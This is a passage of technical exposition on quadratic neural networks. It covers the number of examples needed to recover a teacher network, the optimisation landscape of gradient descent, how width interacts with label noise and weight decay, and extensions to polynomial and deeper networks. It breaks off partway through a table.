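Above the recovery threshold, the smallest-norm solution has rank m*, so any student with at least m* hidden units can represent it, and it remains the smallest-norm interpolator at each of those widths. More generally, Erba and colleagues note that Theorem 1 still holds for a student narrower than d if its number of hidden units is at least the rank of the solution. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* likewise finds that the behaviour of wide networks persists down to some width below d.

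When the teacher is much narrower than the input (m* ≪ d), the recovery threshold approaches

n = 3m*d

The limit is slow to arrive. At d = 1,000 and m* = 10 it gives 30,000 examples, against 23,100 from the full formula, and at m* = 200 it would give 600,000, which is more than the span condition needs. In the limit, Erba and colleagues also give the whole learning curve. Write q = n/(m*d), and measure the test error as a share of the error from always predicting the average label. The share is 1 up to q = ½, and from there to q = 3 it is

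(2/9) q (4 − √(6q − 2))²

Up to q = ½, the smallest-norm interpolator fits every example but has learned nothing useful. Its error is 89% of a constant prediction's at q = 1, 31% at q = 2, and zero at q = 3.

*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) calculates the lowest average test error that any method can reach for the same kind of teacher. The optimal method is allowed to know how the teacher's weights were drawn, including the teacher's width. Erba and colleagues plot this benchmark beside their own curves, and the smallest-norm interpolator needs more examples than the optimal method for perfect recovery.

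The number of free entries in S* limits how much any method can improve on weight decay. With fewer examples than that, other matrices of the same rank also fit the data, and no method can tell which is the teacher's. For the teacher with 200 units, the best possible method needs about 180,100 examples, against 255,600 for the smallest-norm interpolator. For very narrow teachers the number of free entries is close to m*d, so weight decay needs at most about three times as many examples as the best possible method, and it doesn't require knowing the teacher's width.

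## Does gradient descent reach these solutions, and does width help it?

The smallest-norm results describe the lowest point of the training objective, but gradient descent may not reach it. The training error is not convex in the weights W, so gradient descent could stop at a poor fit. Quadratic networks of width at least d don't have this problem. When several interpolators remain, width alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. Without weight decay, that depends on the size of the initial weights.

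### How a narrow network gets stuck

The gradient of the training error with respect to S is G, the average of 2(f(x_i) − y_i)x_ix_iᵀ over the examples. The training error is convex in S, so any S with G = 0 is a global minimum. But gradient descent on the weights follows the gradient 2WG, so it stops wherever WG = 0, which only requires G to vanish on the directions that the hidden units already use. If every weight is zero, for example, the weights never change, however bad the fit.

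Suppose a teacher with one hidden unit computes (x₁ + x₂)², and the training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.2), with labels 1, 1 and 1.44. A student with one hidden unit fits them exactly with weights (1, 1). But the weights (1.18, −0.95) are also a local minimum, where any small change to the weights makes the fit worse. There the student outputs 1.39, 0.90 and 0.98, and its training error is 0.125. Its test error on standard Gaussian inputs is about 18, while always predicting the average label over those inputs gives 8. The second weight has the wrong sign, and changing its sign would mean passing through zero, where the training error is at least 0.36.

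If the student has a second hidden unit whose weights are zero, changing those weights to ε(0.63, 0.78) adds ε² times a rank-one matrix to S and lowers the training error by about 0.13ε². The point is then no longer a local minimum, and training can leave it.

The same reasoning works for any data when m is at least d. Take a point where WG = 0. If W has rank d, then G must be zero and the point is a global minimum. If W has a lower rank, we can rotate the hidden units without changing S so that at least one of them has zero weights. Giving that unit the weights εv changes the training error by about ε²vᵀGv. If this is negative for some v, the point is a saddle with a way down. If it is never negative, G has no negative eigenvalue, and convexity gives, for any positive semidefinite matrix S′,

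training error of S′ ≥ training error of S + tr(GS′) − tr(GS)

Here tr(GS) is zero because WG = 0, and tr(GS′) cannot be negative, so no network of any width fits better than this one. If a network has fewer than d units, their weight vectors may all be linearly independent, which leaves no spare unit to turn on.

### What the landscape theorems require

Du and Lee proved this for m ≥ d with every output weight equal to 1. Their theorem covers any training data and any smooth convex loss, with or without weight decay, because weight decay only adds a multiple of the identity to G. Every saddle also has a direction of strictly negative curvature, so gradient descent from random initial weights avoids the saddles with probability one.

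They also found a weaker condition on width, m(m + 1)/2 > n. For 1,000-dimensional inputs and 10,000 examples, 141 hidden units satisfy it, instead of 1,000. This result requires a small change to the objective, adding the term tr(CS) for a random positive semidefinite matrix C of any size above zero. If training stops at a point that uses all m units in independent directions, then G + C, plus the multiple of the identity from weight decay, must vanish on an m-dimensional space, which imposes m(m + 1)/2 conditions. But G depends on the weights only through the n errors on the training examples. When there are more conditions than errors, a random C rules out such a point with probability one, so there is always a spare unit.

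In the earlier example, with a 200-unit teacher and 300,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a network with 775 units meets this condition. The condition helps only when n is below about d²/2. Some interpolators may generalise badly in that range, so without weight decay an easy landscape does not guarantee a low test error.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that their network, which has fixed output weights of both signs and at least 2d hidden units, has no bad local minima for any data. They also proved that, for a quadratic teacher, Gaussian inputs and a width above d, any point with a small gradient and almost no negative curvature has a small training error if n lies between a constant times d log d and a constant times d². Several algorithms, including gradient descent with small random perturbations, find such a point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the required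 precision tightens.

Their simulations suggest that these widths are sufficient but not necessary. They used 100 examples and ran gradient descent from ten random starts for each of ten random teachers. They counted a teacher as free of bad minima only if every run succeeded. With 10-dimensional inputs, success became more common as width grew. With the width fixed at 10, it also became more common as the input dimension grew, even though the network was then narrower than its input.

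*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the output weights are trained too, there are no spurious valleys once m reaches d. This means that from any starting point, some path leads to the lowest loss without ever going uphill. Below width d, the paper shows that some convex losses do produce bad minima and valleys. The earlier result of Venturi and colleagues needed d(d + 1)/2 units, so for d = 100 the requirement drops from 5,050 to 100.

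However, a path that never goes uphill can be flat, and gradient descent does not follow flat paths. Arjevani and colleagues give an example that works at any width. If the true function is positive everywhere, a network whose hidden weights are all zero and whose output weights are all negative is at a local minimum. Any small change leaves its output zero or negative, so it cannot reduce the loss.

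Training can end at a poor solution because the output weights may be unable to change sign. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the quantity a_j² − ½‖w_j‖² stays constant for each hidden unit. If it starts above zero, the output weight a_j can never reach zero, so it keeps its sign. If every unit starts this way with a positive output weight, the network cannot learn a negative function, however many units it has. Fixing the output weights at 1 avoids the problem when the teacher's output weights are also positive, and having d output weights of each sign avoids it in general.

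### Starting below a barrier

Gamarnik and colleagues used a different argument for teachers whose matrix S* has full rank. By the argument above, a stationary point where W has rank d is a global minimum, so gradient descent can get stuck only at weight matrices of lower rank. They proved that, with enough random examples, every lower-rank matrix has a training error above a fixed level, which they call an energy barrier. For Gaussian inputs, this level is roughly λ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S*. Gradient descent never raises the training error if its steps are small enough, so a run that starts below the barrier stays below it and approaches zero error.

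The proof also shows that gradient descent reaches a point with gradient at most ε in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. Concluding that the student's matrix is then close to S* requires at least d¹⁸ examples, as does the result on small training errors. The other parts of the proof require fewer examples.

It remains to find a starting point below the barrier. For a teacher with m* hidden units and independent random weights of variance 1, starting from S = m*I, where I is the identity matrix, provably works when m* is above a constant times d². A rough calculation explains the d². Each entry of S* differs from the corresponding entry of m*I by about √m*, so the squared differences add up to about m*d², and the test error at the start is about 2m*d². The smallest eigenvalue of S* is close to m*, so the barrier is of order m*². The start is therefore below the barrier only if m* is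 well above d².

Gamarnik and colleagues describe this as a condition of sufficient overparametrisation, but they give teacher and student the same width, and the calculation uses only the teacher's width. A random teacher that wide computes almost m*‖x‖², so the starting network already explains most of the variation in the labels. For d = 100 and m* = 10,000, it leaves only about 1% unexplained. A student with d hidden units can represent m*I, the matrix for m*‖x‖². The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can fit the small remaining variation, but it gives little evidence about how extra width helps a student learn a complicated teacher.

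### Convergence from random weights

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proved that if m is at least d and a quadratic teacher supplies the labels, gradient flow reaches zero training error with probability one. The initial weights can come from any distribution with a density. Above the uniqueness threshold, the network that gradient flow reaches must compute the same function as the teacher.

This theorem gives no convergence rate. In the limit of unlimited data, they proved that the test error after time t is at most C₁/(1 + C₂t) for constants C₁ and C₂. According to a less rigorous calculation for large d, the error eventually falls like 1/(16t²) when the teacher is much narrower than the input, and exponentially when the teacher has at least d units.

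Convergence is slow in directions that don't affect the teacher's output. The student's eigenvalues there have to shrink to zero, and they shrink at a rate proportional to their own square, so they fall only like 1/t. The student learns the directions that do affect the teacher's output much faster. Simulations with d = 8 and teachers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, averaged over 100 runs each, showed the predicted change from quadratic to exponential decay.

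### The phase retrieval comparison

When the teacher has one hidden unit, the task is phase retrieval, and a student with one unit can represent the answer. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared the number of examples that different methods need to recover the teacher. For 1,000-dimensional inputs:

| Method | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 1,130 (1.13d) | theory for large d |
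| Gradient descent, at least d hidden units | 2,000 (2d) | partly proved, small simulations |
| Gradient descent, one hidden unit | 7,000 (7d) | simulations |

If these figures are right, extra width lets gradient descent learn the same function from less than a third of the data. The one-unit student can get stuck, as in the example with weights (1.18, −0.95), while the wide student always has a spare unit. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues stress that the benefit is specific to gradient descent, since message passing needs fewer examples than gradient descent does with either student and would gain nothing from extra width.

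The 2d threshold is only partly proved, though small simulations roughly support it. The 7d and 1.13d figures come from other studies, and the best proof those studies cite for a one-unit student needs d examples times a power of log d. The advantage also depends on plain squares. With centred units, a wide student can fit the data with functions other than the teacher until there are about d²/4 examples, so reaching zero training error is not enough to recover the teacher from 2d examples.

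### Training without weight decay

When other interpolators remain, gradient descent without weight decay can end at any of them, depending on where it starts. Suppose the teacher computes x₁² and the only training example is (1, 0), with label 1. Let S start at α times the identity. The only non-zero entry of the matrix G is the top-left one, so gradient flow moves that entry of S from α to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The trained student computes x₁² + αx₂², and its test error for Gaussian inputs is 3α². This error is 0.0003 when α = 0.01, but when α = 1 it is 3, which is worse than the error of 2 from always predicting the average label. Weight decay would have removed the αx₂² term, because that term adds to the squared weights without improving the fit.

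Extra width can increase test error here. If the hidden weights start as independent random numbers with variance σ², and m is much larger than d, then S starts near mσ² times the identity. With σ = 0.1, that gives α of about 1 for 100 hidden units and about 10 for 1,000, so the test error in this example rises from about 3 to about 300, even though both students fit the training data exactly. Shrinking σ² in proportion to 1/m keeps the initial S the same size as width grows and removes the effect.

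With more data, small initial weights also affect which directions of S grow first. Gradient flow changes S at the rate −2(GS + SG), so S changes slowly in directions where it is small, in proportion to its current size there. When S starts near zero, its eigenvalues first grow exponentially, fastest in the directions where the teacher's matrix is largest. If the start is small enough, those eigenvalues reach full size while the others are still negligible, so S is close to a low-rank matrix when the training error gets near zero.

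Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured, based on experiments, that gradient descent on such a factorised matrix prefers solutions with a small nuclear norm, as weight decay does. Li and colleagues proved a version of this for matrix sensing. Their measurement matrices can have independent Gaussian entries, unlike the matrices xxᵀ of a quadratic network, and their student has d hidden units. Starting from S = α²I, gradient descent recovers a teacher matrix of rank m* from about d·m*² measurements, up to logarithmic factors, in about √m* iterations if the eigenvalues of S* are of similar size. The remaining error is proportional to α and does not depend on the number of weights.

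The guarantee also holds over many steps, so training need not stop at a particular moment. With learning rate η, d = 100 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, it holds from roughly 28/η steps to roughly 10,000/η steps, up to constants. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the test error depended on the size of the starting weights and stayed stable during long runs.

The factorisation S = WᵀW is essential for generalisation. Li and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the entries of S, even from a small start, converges to a solution that does not generalise. Updates to W scale with W, which slows the growth of the small eigenvalues that come from the noise of having too few measurements.

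Their proof does not carry over directly to quadratic networks. It requires the average squared measurement of any low-rank matrix to be close to that matrix's squared size, a condition called the restricted isometry property. The measurement matrices xxᵀ violate it. Take the matrix x₁x₁ᵀ built from the first training input, scaled to size 1. Its average squared measurement should be close to 1, but the first measurement alone contributes about d²/n, which is far larger than 1 when n is near d·m*² and the teacher is narrow.

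Li and colleagues therefore modified the algorithm and proved recovery from about d·m*⁵ examples, again up to logarithms and a further factor that grows when the eigenvalues of S* differ in size. For d = 1,000 and m* = 10, d·m*⁵ is 100 million, compared with about 100,000 measurements in the matrix-sensing theorem and about 23,100 examples from the large-d formula for the smallest-norm interpolator with centred units. The span condition would already guarantee recovery from 500,500 examples. Li and colleagues expect the fifth power to be an artefact of the proof. For now, their theorem improves on the span condition only for very narrow teachers or very large d.

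### Students narrower than the input

The theorems for m ≥ d leave open whether a student with fewer than d units will usually get stuck, but with unlimited Gaussian data it does not. In that setting, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023) proved in *On the Impact of Overparameterization* that gradient flow from random weights recovers the teacher with probability one whenever the student is at least as wide as the teacher (m ≥ m*). Every local minimum is also global at any width.

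A student with m units, fewer than the teacher has, learns the teacher's m largest eigenvalues and increases each by the sum of the missing ones divided by m + 2. If S* has eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, a student with two units ends with 3.25 and 2.25. Copying 3 and 2 exactly would give a test error of 3. The increase partly makes up for the missing trace and lowers the error to 2.5.

A one-unit student with a one-unit teacher has no bad minima when data are unlimited, although the student with three examples had a bad minimum. The extra width compensates for few examples. The result also depends on Gaussian inputs. Arjevani and colleagues proved that for other input distributions, including ones with independent coordinates, the same problem generally has exponentially more stationary points, and they warn against relying on theory that covers only Gaussian data.

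*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* studies gradient flow with weight decay, run to the end of training on a limited number of examples. The units are centred, the widths are proportional to d, and the number of examples is proportional to d². The trained matrix has the same form as in the theorem of Erba and colleagues, except that only the m largest positive eigenvalues remain.

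This makes width irrelevant once the student has at least as many hidden units as the rank of the solution that a student of width d would reach. Any such student reaches the same solution. More weight decay lowers this threshold because it lowers the solution's rank. Such a student can represent the solution, as noted in the previous section, and the new claim is that gradient flow finds it.

Width also affects how fast gradient descent converges. Above that number of units, the squared distance between S and its final value shrinks with training time t like 1/t³ for large d, and below it like 1/t. Training ten times longer therefore cuts the remaining squared distance by a factor of 1,000 in the wider networks and 10 in the narrower ones.

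These results are not fully proven, because their derivation assumes that the effects of early training eventually fade and replaces the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian ones. Simulations with d = 100 support them, closely matching the predicted training errors, test errors and eigenvalues, even for a student with 35 units and a teacher with 30.

Students below the threshold width may still reach the best fit their width allows. In the same analysis, when a little random noise is added to gradient flow and then reduced to zero, the weights concentrate on global minima and obey the same equations. Girardin and colleagues used another non-rigorous method to derive matching equations for the global minima, which agree well with gradient descent at convergence. The good performance of narrow students here is consistent with the phase retrieval figures, because those are for a student with one unit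 learning from a number of examples proportional to d, whereas here the student's width grows with d and it has on the order of d² examples.

The equations assume weight decay, and letting it shrink to zero does not give the same result as training without it. When the decay shrinks to zero only after training has run to the end, it erases what remains of the initial weights. Without weight decay, gradient flow can keep that remainder when there are few enough examples that several matrices fit them, as the student that computes x₁² + αx₂² does. *High-Dimensional Analysis* conjectures a separate recovery threshold for training without weight decay and supports it with simulations, but does not prove it.

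## With noisy labels, can extra width do harm?

The thresholds for recovering the teacher all assume exact labels. If each label is instead the teacher's output plus an independent random error with variance v, no quadratic network of any width can fit more than d(d + 1)/2 examples exactly. With fewer examples, some networks may still fit every label, but only by fitting the errors too.

This has a cost that no interpolator can avoid. Let A = S* − S, as before, and take centred units. If the student fits every label, then x_iᵀAx_i − tr A equals minus the error in label i, for every i, so A cannot be zero. A has about d²/2 free entries, and fitting n random numbers puts n linear equations on them. For Gaussian inputs and large d, the standard formula for the smallest solution of such a system gives

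test error ≥ v · n / (d²/2 − n)

where the test error compares the student with the teacher's exact output and leaves out noise in fresh labels. For d = 1,000, the lower bound is v/4 with 100,000 examples and v with 250,000. It holds at every width and for every way of training. But when n is far below d²/2 the bound is close to zero, so a network can in principle fit the noise almost for free. How close a trained network comes to that depends on weight decay, the teacher and the width.

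### The peak at full width

The theorem of Erba and colleagues, which gives the exact test error at every width of d or more, also covers noisy labels. They plotted this error against the number of examples for a teacher of width d/5 and noise of variance 0.5, about a fifth of the variance of the exact labels. As they reduced the weight decay, the test error developed a sharp peak at the number of examples where the training error, with vanishing weight decay, stops being zero. The peak disappeared when they tuned the weight decay separately for each number of examples.

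The cause of the peak is similar to the one Nakkiran and colleagues suggested for deep networks. Just before the peak, hardly any matrix fits all the labels, and any that does must be badly distorted. With more examples, no matrix can fit every label, and the errors in different labels partly cancel.

Noise also changes the number of examples at which fitting becomes impossible. For d = 1,000 and a teacher of width 200, only one interpolator remains at about 340,000 examples if the labels are exact. As the noise grows, the threshold falls towards d²/4, or 250,000 examples, because labels that are nearly all noise are as hard to fit as random numbers. These results do not depend on the width once it reaches d, so adding more hidden units neither causes nor removes the peak.

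For teachers much narrower than the input, Erba and colleagues also worked out how much the noise costs. Let s be the noise variance divided by the variance of the exact labels. Unless the weight decay is strong, the student learns nothing until n exceeds ½(1 + s)m*d, so noise as large as the signal doubles the number of examples needed to get started. With many more examples, the test error as a share of the error from always predicting the average label approaches

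3s · m*d/n

Least squares with m*d coefficients, as many as the teacher has weights, would give an error of s·m*d/n. A student with a million hidden units has about three times that error, and the error does not grow with the student's width.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* finds the same double descent in the number of examples for gradient flow with weight decay. For students narrower than d, the peak's position depends on the student's width as well as the teacher's width and the noise. The paper's simulations also show overfitting during training, with the test error rising as the network starts to fit the label noise.

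### A teacher with no natural width

Girardin and colleagues fixed the number of examples and varied the width, both below and above d. They used Gaussian inputs, centred units and noisy labels, and trained with weight decay. The earlier teachers had m* hidden units of similar importance and no others, whereas the eigenvalues of this teacher follow a power law: the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−γ), for some γ above ½. With γ = 1, the second direction is half as strong as the first and the tenth is a tenth as strong, so there is always more to learn, but each further direction contributes less. A student that learns the m strongest directions perfectly and nothing else has a test error of about m^(1−2γ), as a share of the error from always predicting the average label. All errors below are given as shares of that error.

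Their prediction for the trained matrix S has the same form as the one described for gradient flow. They add to S* a random symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −2δ and 2δ, subtract a constant from every eigenvalue of the sum, and keep only the m largest positive eigenvalues. The value of δ depends on the number of examples, the noise, the weight decay and the width.

Whether the student learns a teacher direction depends on whether that direction's eigenvalue is larger than δ. If it is, the sum of S* and the random matrix has a separate eigenvalue above 2δ, and its eigenvector points roughly in the teacher's direction. If it is smaller, no separate eigenvalue appears for that direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues between −2δ and 2δ are almost unrelated to the teacher, so a student that uses hidden units for them is fitting label noise.

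### A worked case

This calculation uses γ = 1, inputs of d = 10,000 numbers, and n = d^1.5, or one million, examples. It assumes that the noise is about as large as the signal and that the weight decay is weak. It ignores constant factors because the scaling laws of Girardin and colleagues describe only how the error grows or shrinks as powers of d.

In these units the teacher's i-th eigenvalue is 100/i, so the first four are 100, 50, 33 and 25. The noise level δ is about d/√n = 10, which matches the tenth eigenvalue, so about ten teacher directions stand out from the noise. The test error is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of S* − S, divided by d.

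| Width m | Teacher directions learned | Noise directions fitted | Error, weak weight decay | Error, tuned weight decay | Error, exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 10 | 190 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 630 | 10 | 620 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 620 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

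The columns that count directions refer to noisy labels and weak weight decay.

Up to width 10, the student uses every hidden unit to fit a teacher direction, starting with the strongest. The error comes from the directions it has too few units to fit, and it falls as 1/m.

The eleventh unit can't learn anything useful, because the eleventh teacher direction is weaker than the noise. Training still uses the unit, because fitting some of the label errors lowers the training error. This adds to S a direction unrelated to the teacher, with an eigenvalue of about 10, which raises the test error by 10²/10,000 = 0.01. Ninety such units add 0.9, so the student of width 100 does no better than always predicting the average label, although it has learned the same ten teacher directions as the student of width 10.

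At width 100, the network also has as many weights as examples and can just fit every label. The approximate formulas on either side of this point both give an error of about 1. At width 100 itself, the error is larger and proportional to the weight decay to the power −2/3, so it grows as the weight decay shrinks. With a thousandth of the tuned weight decay, it would be about 100.

From width 100 upwards, the network interpolates, and extra width spreads a fixed amount of noise over more directions. At width m there are about m noise directions, each with an eigenvalue of about 1,000/m. These eigenvalues always add up to about 1,000, but the test error depends on the sum of their squares, which is about 1,000²/m. Dividing by 10,000 gives an error of 100/m, so doubling the width halves the error.

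The improvement stops at about 630 units. That is the rank of the smallest-norm interpolator, so even a tiny amount of weight decay leaves any units beyond that at zero, and a network with a million hidden units has the same error as one with 630.

In this model, extra width either lowers the test error of a network that already interpolates noisy labels or leaves it unchanged. Extra width does harm earlier, between widths 10 and 100, when the network has learned all it can but is not yet wide enough to spread the noise thinly. Xue and colleagues saw a final ascent in image classifiers, where the error rises again at very large widths, but this model does not show one.

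Label noise accounts for all of the harm. With exact labels and very weak weight decay, the error falls as width grows, reaches 0.01 at width 100, and stays there, so Girardin and colleagues conclude that larger width is always preferable in that case. With noisy labels, the network of width 100 has the highest error, although it is the narrowest network to reach the lowest error when the labels are exact.

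### When a wide network stays worse than a narrow one

The table also gives the widest networks a slightly higher error than the network of width 10, but the calculation is too rough for that difference to mean much. The ratio of the two errors, 0.16 to 0.1, is d^0.05, which is smaller than the constants the calculation leaves out. This ratio would not reach 10 until d was 10²⁰.

With more examples the gap becomes real. The general formulas for weak weight decay, when n lies between d and d², are as follows.

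| Phase | Widths | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Low width | up to (n/d)^(1/2γ) | m^(1−2γ) |
| Overfitting before interpolation | from there to n/d | md/n |
| Decay after interpolation | above n/d | n/(md), until it reaches the full-width value |
| Full width | the rest | the larger of (d/n)^(1−1/2γ) and (n/d²)^(2/5) |

The first expression in the last row is the error from teacher directions hidden by the noise. The second is the error from fitting the noise, and it rises with n. For γ = 1 and d = 10,000, the two are equal at about 600,000 examples. With fewer examples, a very wide network has the same error as the best narrow one, up to constants. With 40 million examples, the best width is about 63, which gives an error of about 0.016, while every network with more than about 6,000 units has an error of about 0.7, more than 40 times as high.

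Above d² examples, which is 100 million here, no width is enough to fit the noise, so the decay in error that follows interpolation disappears. The error then rises until m = d and stays at d²/n for larger widths. With 10 billion examples, the error is about 0.001 at width 1,000 and 0.01 at widths of 10,000 or more. Every teacher direction stands out from the noise only above d^(1+2γ) examples, a trillion in this case, and extra width then does no harm at any point.

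### Three ways to avoid fitting the noise

Stronger weight decay subtracts a larger constant from each eigenvalue. In the worked case, the eigenvalues that come from noise alone reach about 10 (ignoring the factor of 2 in 2δ), so subtracting slightly more than that removes all of them. The ten learned eigenvalues shrink by the same amount, which adds about 0.01 each to the error, or about 0.1 in total. This is the same order as the error from the directions the student misses. So any network of width 10 or more has an error of about 0.1, and its S has only about ten non-zero eigenvalues. If the training error is a sum over the examples, the right penalty on tr S grows like √n and does not depend on the width.

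Limiting the width to 10 has much the same effect because it leaves no extra units to fit the noise, so Girardin and colleagues describe width as an implicit regulariser. The best width grows with the number of examples, as (n/d)^(1/2γ), until it reaches d.

A third way is to train at full width with weak weight decay, then prune the network by keeping only the largest eigenvalues of S and rebuilding a narrower network from them. Pruning the full-width student to 100 units gives an error of about 0.1, while training a 100-unit student from the start gives about 1. The full-width student spreads the noise over 620 directions with eigenvalues of at most about 1.6. The ninety of these that survive pruning add only about 0.02 to the error, because they fit only part of the noise.

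All three routes reach an error of order (d/n)^(1−1/2γ) when n is below d^(1+2γ), and d²/n above it. No method can do better, even one that knows how the teacher was generated. Girardin and colleagues conclude that none of the three is inherently better, at least in their growth rates. Tuning the width or the weight decay may take several training runs, whereas pruning needs a single run at full width, where the training problem has no bad local minima. The routes also interfere with each other. If the weight decay is already too strong, narrowing the network cannot restore the teacher directions it has suppressed, and if the network is too narrow, no choice of weight decay makes up for the missing units.

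### Evidence for the width results

The predictions below width d have no full proof, unlike Erba and colleagues' theorem for m ≥ d. Girardin and colleagues derived them using methods from statistical physics and two assumptions that they call leaps of faith. They applied equations derived for n proportional to d² to other growth rates of n. They also assumed that the equations remain valid when the width limits the rank of S, which makes the training problem non-convex. This second assumption, known as replica symmetry, is roughly that the best solutions do not split into many separate groups.

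They tested the predictions on networks with 400 inputs, trained with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the training objective from recent steps. In one set of runs, with γ = 1.25 and a tenth of the weight decay at which the regimes change, the test errors matched the predicted curves across widths and sample sizes, even for a network with a single hidden unit. Choosing the best width for each sample size gave the predicted best rate.

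Another set of runs used about 48,000 examples, γ = 0.75 and label noise with an eighth of the variance of the exact labels. The test error had no peak with strong weight decay, but with weak enough decay it fell, rose to a pronounced peak and fell again as the width grew. The training error dropped and then levelled off near the width where the test error peaked. This is double descent in width, as in the image-classification experiments, but in this model one can identify the hidden units that cause it.

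Another experiment varied the noise at about 26,500 examples and γ = 0.6, close to the point where narrow and wide networks have the same predicted growth rate. With more noise, a narrow network did best. As the noise decreased, the best width jumped to the much larger value at which the full-width plateau begins. In that range the growth rates are equal, so which network does better depends on the constants.

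The details near the peak may be unreliable because they assume replica symmetry, which is right only if a stability condition holds. Girardin and colleagues calculate that the condition holds at low width and at full width. In between, when the network has room for some but not all of the noise directions, it holds only if n is well above d² log d, so it fails for widths between about 10 and 630 in the worked case. They doubt, though, that the condition means much outside the setting in which it arose.

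One constant is also wrong. The paper's formula for the height of the peak places it at n = 2md when m is much smaller than d. But a student of that width has only about md free parameters, and each noisy label puts one equation on them, so it cannot fit more than about md labels exactly. The peak therefore cannot be at 2md. The scaling laws are unaffected, because they use only the claim that the peak occurs when n and md are of the same order.

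The predictions are supported by the match between their equations and those of *High-Dimensional Analysis*, though neither set has been fully proved. L-BFGS also came close to the predicted errors, even though it isn't guaranteed to find a global minimum for a narrow student. This evidence gives good support for the overall shape of the curves, but not for the constants around the peak.

### Other scaling laws for quadratic networks

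In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the same power-law teacher at full width (m ≥ d) and asked how the error depends on the number of examples n and the weight decay. Here, harmful overfitting appears as an error that rises with more data. For d = 10,000, γ = 1 and weak weight decay, the error falls like √(d/n) until about 600,000 examples, where it is about 0.13. It then rises to a peak near 100 million examples and falls like d²/n afterwards. With tuned weight decay, the error keeps falling like √(d/n) up to a trillion examples.

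In their analysis the peak grows without limit as the weight decay shrinks, whereas in Erba and colleagues' curves it stays finite, because the two use different teachers. For a teacher of width d/5, the average eigenvalue stays well above zero, which limits how far the noise can distort a matrix that cannot have negative eigenvalues. With the power law, a few eigenvalues make up nearly all of the total, so the average eigenvalue is close to zero when d is large. Near the peak, such a teacher constrains the student barely more than having no teacher would.

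Defilippis and colleagues also split the error into three parts that one can read off the eigenvalues of the trained S:

- Underfitting is the contribution of teacher directions that the noise or the weight decay hides.
- Overfitting is the contribution of the many small eigenvalues that come from noise.
- Approximation error comes from learned directions whose eigenvalues or eigenvectors are slightly wrong.

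Weight decay reduces the overfitting part and may increase the other two, so the best amount is just enough to remove the noise eigenvalues. Below about 600,000 examples in the case above, the noise eigenvalues contribute so little that weaker weight decay does equally well. Like the full-width results of Girardin and colleagues, their results rely on a conjecture that extends a proven theorem beyond its range. The conjecture's predictions closely matched trained networks with 100 to 800 inputs.

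Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, did prove their scaling laws, but for a setting where overfitting cannot occur. Their labels are exact, and their student either trains on unlimited data or takes one gradient step per example and never sees it again. For γ above ½, the error after a suitably rescaled training time t is of order

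t^(−(2γ−1)/γ) + m^(1−2γ)

With γ = 1 this is 1/t + 1/m. Training learns the teacher's directions one at a time, the j-th after a time proportional to j^γ. Each new direction causes a sudden drop in the error, and these drops add up to a smooth power law. The version that takes one step per example updates only the directions of the weights, then fits their sizes in a short final stage. It reaches the smallest error its width allows, up to a vanishing term, using d times a power of log d examples.

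Width affects only the second term, which always falls as m grows. It scales as m^(1−2γ), as in the low-width phase of Girardin and colleagues, where the student has too few units for noise to matter. The later phases require repeated training on a fixed set of noisy labels, because only then can spare units reduce the training error by fitting mistakes in the labels.

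## Does the result carry over to other activations and deeper networks?

For polynomial activations, the result holds at any depth, but the number of examples it requires grows steeply with the degree and the number of layers. For sigmoid and ReLU networks, a weaker version holds if the size of the output weights is limited, but it is false without such a limit.

### What extra units add when the activation is not a polynomial

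Two hidden units can have nearly equal weights, w and w + εu, and opposite output weights, −v/ε and v/ε. When ε is small, their combined output is roughly v σ′(w·x)(u·x), where σ′ is the slope of the activation. This is linear in the d entries of u, so fitting n labels with m/2 such pairs means solving n linear equations in md/2 unknowns.

The theorem on fitting arbitrary labels in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* builds on this idea. For activations that are not polynomials, it assumes that m is even and md is at least 2n. A network with a continuously differentiable activation cannot fit every set of labels if m(d + 2) is less than n. For 6,000 inputs of 100 numbers each, 120 hidden units are enough and 58 are too few.

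With σ(z) = z², the pair outputs 2v(w·x)(u·x). This is a sum of products of two coordinates for any w and u, so the limit of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions still applies however many pairs there are. An activation z^k has a similar limit, and the theorem covers it only when n is at most the number of different products of k coordinates, which is 171,700 for a cubic activation and 100 input coordinates.

With a polynomial activation, the functions a network can compute lie in a space whose finite dimension doesn't depend on the width, so enough examples determine the function at every width. This doesn't hold for a ReLU or a sigmoid, because a wider network can always fit more examples. However many examples there are, a wide enough network can fit them with more than one function.

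### Higher degrees and more layers

If the activation is a polynomial of degree k, each hidden layer multiplies the degree by k. A network with L hidden layers therefore computes a polynomial of degree D = k^L in its inputs. Such a polynomial has

(d + 1)(d + 2)…(d + D) / D!

coefficients, whatever the width of the layers. Emschwiller and colleagues proved that this number of random inputs is enough, provided they come from a distribution with a joint density and the labels are noiseless. With probability one, every student with the teacher's depth and activation that interpolates then computes the teacher's function exactly. The proof is the quadratic argument with a longer list of products.

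For k = 2 and one hidden layer, the formula gives d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1, which is the quadratic threshold plus the linear and constant terms that plain squares lack. For inputs of 100 numbers:

| Degree of activation | Hidden layers | Degree of the network | Examples |
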